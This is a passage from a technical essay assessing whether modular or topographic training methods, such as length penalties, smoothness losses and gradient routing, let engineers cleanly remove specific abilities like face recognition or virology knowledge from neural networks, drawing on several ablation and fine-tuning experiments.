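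Removing a group of units can do more damage if their responses are correlated. The sum of nine uncorrelated signals, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 3 because their variations partly cancel, whereas the sum of nine identical signals has a standard deviation of 9. A patch of units that respond alike and feed the same place through weights of the same sign therefore has more influence than the same number of uncorrelated units.

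The edge of a patch is also hard to define. Suppose a score for face preference is 1.0 at the centre of a patch and falls by 0.1 with each step outwards. If we remove every unit that scores 0.5 or more, we keep units at 0.4 that may still help to recognise faces, and lose units at 0.5 that may help with other objects. The smoothness loss encourages this kind of gradual change, so it makes a clear boundary less likely.

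Cutting a small hole in the patch may do little damage. If nine neighbours carry the same signal and the next layer averages them, removing one weakens the signal by 11 per cent. Increasing the other eight weights by an eighth restores it, and retraining can easily find that change. A larger hole is more likely to remove the ability, but it also removes more units from neighbouring patches. The redundancy that a smoothness loss encourages can therefore make the third and fourth conditions harder to meet.

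### Separate modules that need each other

Liu and colleagues' network for adding numbers modulo 59 is a warning against judging modules by eye. Its three modules look clearly separate in the network diagram, but removing any one of them cut accuracy sharply from 100 per cent:

| Module removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| A | 15.25% |
| B | 29.33% |
| C | 33.67% |

Chance accuracy is 1.7 per cent, so the damaged networks could still do part of the task. Liu and colleagues compare the three modules to majority voting for error correction. In a simple majority vote, though, two correct voters would still win without the third. The modules seem to supply partial evidence that the output layer adds together.

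A simplified model shows how this could work. Modules A and B each represent the numbers in a circle. Suppose a module gives each possible answer a score of $\cos(2\pi k\delta/59)$, where $\delta$ is the answer's distance from the right one and k is the number of times the representation goes round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 58. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.994, a lead of only 0.006 that a small error could reverse. Adding the scores from a second module with k = 8 raises the lead over the closest wrong answer to 0.32, because answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on the other.

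The modules therefore look separate until the outputs, which all three strongly influence. The network also has only one ability, so cutting out a module couldn't remove one ability and leave another intact. The network that computed two unrelated formulas in parallel strands would be a much better subject. Removing one strand should stop the network from computing one formula and leave the other unchanged, as long as the connections too thin to see in the diagram are negligible.

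### Disabling a direction of movement

Soligo and colleagues tested modules that do different jobs. In their grid-world networks, each module mainly controlled movement along one axis. They disabled a module by replacing all its parameters with −50, then recorded the agent's behaviour over 10,000 episodes:

| Network | Actions affected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional obstacle world | Forward and backward | 83% |
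| Two-key world, strong length penalty | Up and down | 95% |
| Two-key world, weak length penalty | Up and down | 91% |
| Two-key world, weak length penalty, other module | Left and right | 42% |

This is some of the best evidence that a length penalty can give separate abilities separate wiring. In the obstacle worlds, agents with a module cut out succeeded less often, since an agent that cannot move along one axis will miss some goals even if the rest of its network works well. But the share of their actions that ended in failure did not rise, and Soligo and colleagues conclude that the remaining modules could still make good decisions.

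Setting parameters to −50 differs from removing them, though. If the weights leading to an action's score are −50, any positive activation pushes the score far down, and the agent rarely chooses that action. If those weights were zero, the score would no longer depend on the module's activity, but the agent might still choose the action at random. Some of the reduction in the table could therefore come from suppressing the actions rather than from removing the module.

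Soligo and colleagues also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. In the three-dimensional world, this cut average success by 73 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when they used −50. In the two-key world with the strong penalty, the up and down actions normally led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module disabled and to 1 to 103 with its signs reversed. A module that still works but gives wrong signals can do much more harm than a disabled one, which is a good reason to delete a module completely instead of corrupting it.

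Both modules in the two-key world use the input that identifies the correct key. An engineer could remove the module for moving up and down, and the other module would still have this information. But removing the input, and with it the network's knowledge of which key is correct, would harm both directions of movement.

### Damaging a patch in a length-penalty network

Blauch and colleagues tested more closely what happens when you cut out a patch. They damaged the last of their network's three sheets and measured how well the network could still recognise faces, objects and scenes.

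Blauch and colleagues first removed circular areas centred on the place where selectivity for one category was highest. Removing a circle containing 20 per cent of the units harmed performance on the target category most, but it also significantly harmed performance on the other two. The circle might have included units that weren't selective for the target category, because the selective patches are not perfectly round. The researchers therefore ranked the units by selectivity and removed the highest-ranked ones regardless of position. When they removed the same number of units this way, the damage to the other categories was smaller but still significant.

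Units specialised for one category also seem to help recognise the others. Choosing a better boundary for the module could reduce the damage to the other categories but probably not eliminate it. In two simpler versions of the network, recognition of all three categories got worse as the researchers removed 30 and then 40 per cent of the units in order of their selectivity for faces.

Surprisingly, the ranked removal also did less damage to the target category than the circular one, possibly because it left surviving units among the removed ones. These neighbours could partly make up for the missing units, whereas the circle removed whole neighbourhoods. If so, a compact cut is better for removing the target ability, though a ranked cut does less damage to the others.

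Other length penalties might lead to less overlap. An absolute penalty, for example, produces more exact zeros than the one Blauch and colleagues used, so it might have left fewer connections between the patches.

### Targeting patches in a large pretrained model

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) applied a smoothness loss on a much larger scale in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters that accepts text, images, video and sound, and called the result Topo-Omni.

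After each layer, they added a square matrix that converts the layer's activations into the activity of units on a sheet, and a second matrix that converts this activity back. They joined the layers' sheets into one so that the loss, unlike TopoLM's, could also act across layers. They then fine-tuned the model on 4,364 videos, using the original model's captions as the correct answers.

The spatial loss did not measurably reduce accuracy. On a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 43.7 per cent for a model with the same fine-tuning but no spatial loss. This may be partly because the second matrix reverses the first, so training can rearrange and mix the activity on the sheet without changing what the next layer receives. For the same reason, a tidy sheet is not evidence that the model's original connections have become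 more separate.

To suppress face-selective units, AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated the difference between each unit's average responses to faces and to other categories. They subtracted a multiple of this difference from the responses of the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the image-processing part of the model. The model then almost completely failed to identify faces, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely intact. Suppressing the units for those other categories had only a modest effect on the model's accuracy on faces.

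They also added the difference instead of subtracting it. When they did this to 15 per cent of the face-selective units, the model identified nearly every picture as a face. The same intervention had much weaker effects for bodies, scenes and objects.

This is strong evidence that the face units influence the model's output, and it meets the first two conditions fairly well for the four categories tested. But subtracting an average difference does not remove the units or all the information they carry. Suppose a unit's average response is 4 to faces and 1 to everything else, and it responds with 3.5 to one face and 4.5 to another. Subtracting the difference of 3 changes those two responses to 0.5 and 1.5. The unit's average response to faces now matches its normal average for everything else, but it still distinguishes between the two faces just as well.

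AlKhamissi and colleagues searched Topo-Omni's whole sheet and found units selective for visual categories in the language part as well as the part that processes images. Some of the units in the language part may just pass on signals from the image part, so they are not necessarily independent copies. But text goes directly to the language part, so suppressing the image units cannot remove information about faces that comes from text.

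The experiment also doesn't show how much the layout helped. AlKhamissi and colleagues found about as many selective units, with similar selectivity, in the model without a spatial loss, but those units were scattered. They acknowledge that similar interventions are possible in models without a layout, since a program can find selective units wherever they are. Repeating the suppression in the model without a spatial loss would show whether the patches make the removal cleaner or only easier to see.

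### When position matters physically

Compact patches are more useful when the tool acts on a particular location, as an electrode does. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used versions of TDANN, the vision network with a smoothness loss, to plan electrical stimulation in two macaques.

They compared the model's responses to 4,000 images with recordings from electrodes in each monkey's inferior temporal cortex, and found the position on the model's sheet that best matched the electrodes. They then simulated stimulation at different points, with added activity that fell exponentially with distance from the electrode and so affected a neighbourhood of units. Finally, they stimulated the matching places in the monkeys' brains while the animals chose which of two pictures matched one they had just seen.

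In the first experiment, the model's predictions correlated with the changes in the monkeys' choices (0.58 for one animal and 0.53 for the other), but stimulation did not shift the choices significantly overall. In the second experiment, stimulation shifted the choices significantly, but the correlation was only 0.09. Only one monkey took part, because the signal from the other's electrodes had deteriorated.

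The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that a functional map can guide an intervention in a brain, though neither experiment produced both results. Stimulation adds activity, so it can show that a place influences behaviour, but not that the behaviour would fail without that place or that no other place could take over.

### The missing retraining test

In their main accounts of these experiments, Liu, Soligo, Blauch, AlKhamissi and their colleagues measure the effects of each intervention directly and describe no attempt to restore the lost ability afterwards. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but these experiments do not test the fourth condition for either spatial loss.

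The experiment would not be difficult on a small scale. You could train networks on two separate tasks with a length penalty, a smoothness loss or neither, remove the same number of units active on one task from each network, and retrain them all on the same small set of examples. For each kind of training, you would also need a comparison network that had never learned the removed task. A network should recover slowly from losing a separately wired module if that module contained the only copy of the ability. It should recover faster from losing a patch if the patch's surviving neighbours carry much of the same signal. Both predictions are plausible but could be wrong, because even a network that has lost a whole module may have general features that make the task easy to relearn.

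### Choosing where an ability goes

Neither spatial loss determines where each ability ends up, because neither contains a label such as "virology". Fixing the inputs or outputs can influence the layout, but the engineer still has to find the relevant units after training, and they may be spread across several modules.

Separate wiring does not guarantee separate abilities either. Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a loss that discouraged interactions between clusters of units. This produced smaller circuits, but the clusters did not become more specialised for particular tasks.

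Gradient routing starts from the labels instead. Cloud and colleagues choose which units may learn from each example and block the gradient to the others. The output of a layer becomes

$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\operatorname{stop}(a),$$

where a is the ordinary activation and m is a mask for the current example. The function "stop" leaves the value unchanged but prevents any gradient from passing through it. The output is therefore still a, but where m is 0, the example cannot change the weights that produced that activation.

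Cloud and colleagues added units to a small language model so that they could later remove what it learned from certain words in stories about forests and trees. They directed that learning to the added units during training, then deleted them. Afterward, they fine-tuned the model briefly on other stories to repair the side effects. They also applied the method to a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

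The labels do not have to be complete. In another language model, Cloud and colleagues routed the learning for the word "California" to a single number in the list that passes between layers. After training, this number was also associated with words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words. They call this effect absorption. Once some units specialise in a subject, they may also learn much of the related unlabelled material.

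Roland and colleagues develop this idea in GRAM, which adds a small module for each labelled subject to every feedforward layer of a transformer. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the network learns from only some of them. On general text, the modules are usually switched off, so the shared part has to work without them.

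GRAM can meet the second condition without low cut weight. The output of a GRAM module goes directly into the signal that later layers read, so its connections to the rest of the network can be strong. The network keeps its other abilities when the module is removed because it has been trained with the module absent.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp programming in an 800-million-parameter model. Switching off a module gave results close to those of a model trained without that module's subject, and fine-tuning on half a million tokens of target text changed this little. By contrast, fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied after ordinary training. GRAM also stayed close to models trained without the target data at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model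 of each kind at 2 billion and above.

When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, GRAM still removed abilities fairly well. On the removed subjects, it performed like an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training. A model trained with the labelled examples filtered out performed like one that had completed 85 per cent, because it had learned from all the unlabelled ones.

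Stronger separation can make the complete model worse before anything is removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method in which strict separation kept the full model from becoming very capable in biology. A looser version learned biology better, but its compute penalty, a measure of lost training efficiency, was still 30 per cent for biology, compared with 3 per cent for related subjects such as medicine and chemistry. Removing the biology units from this version still took away most of its knowledge of biology.

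Gradient routing needs someone to name the ability and label at least some of the relevant data before training. The spatial losses need neither, so they could reveal modules nobody thought to look for. Labels also do not solve the problem of the shared key in Soligo and colleagues' grid world. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the target ability overlaps substantially with one you want to keep.
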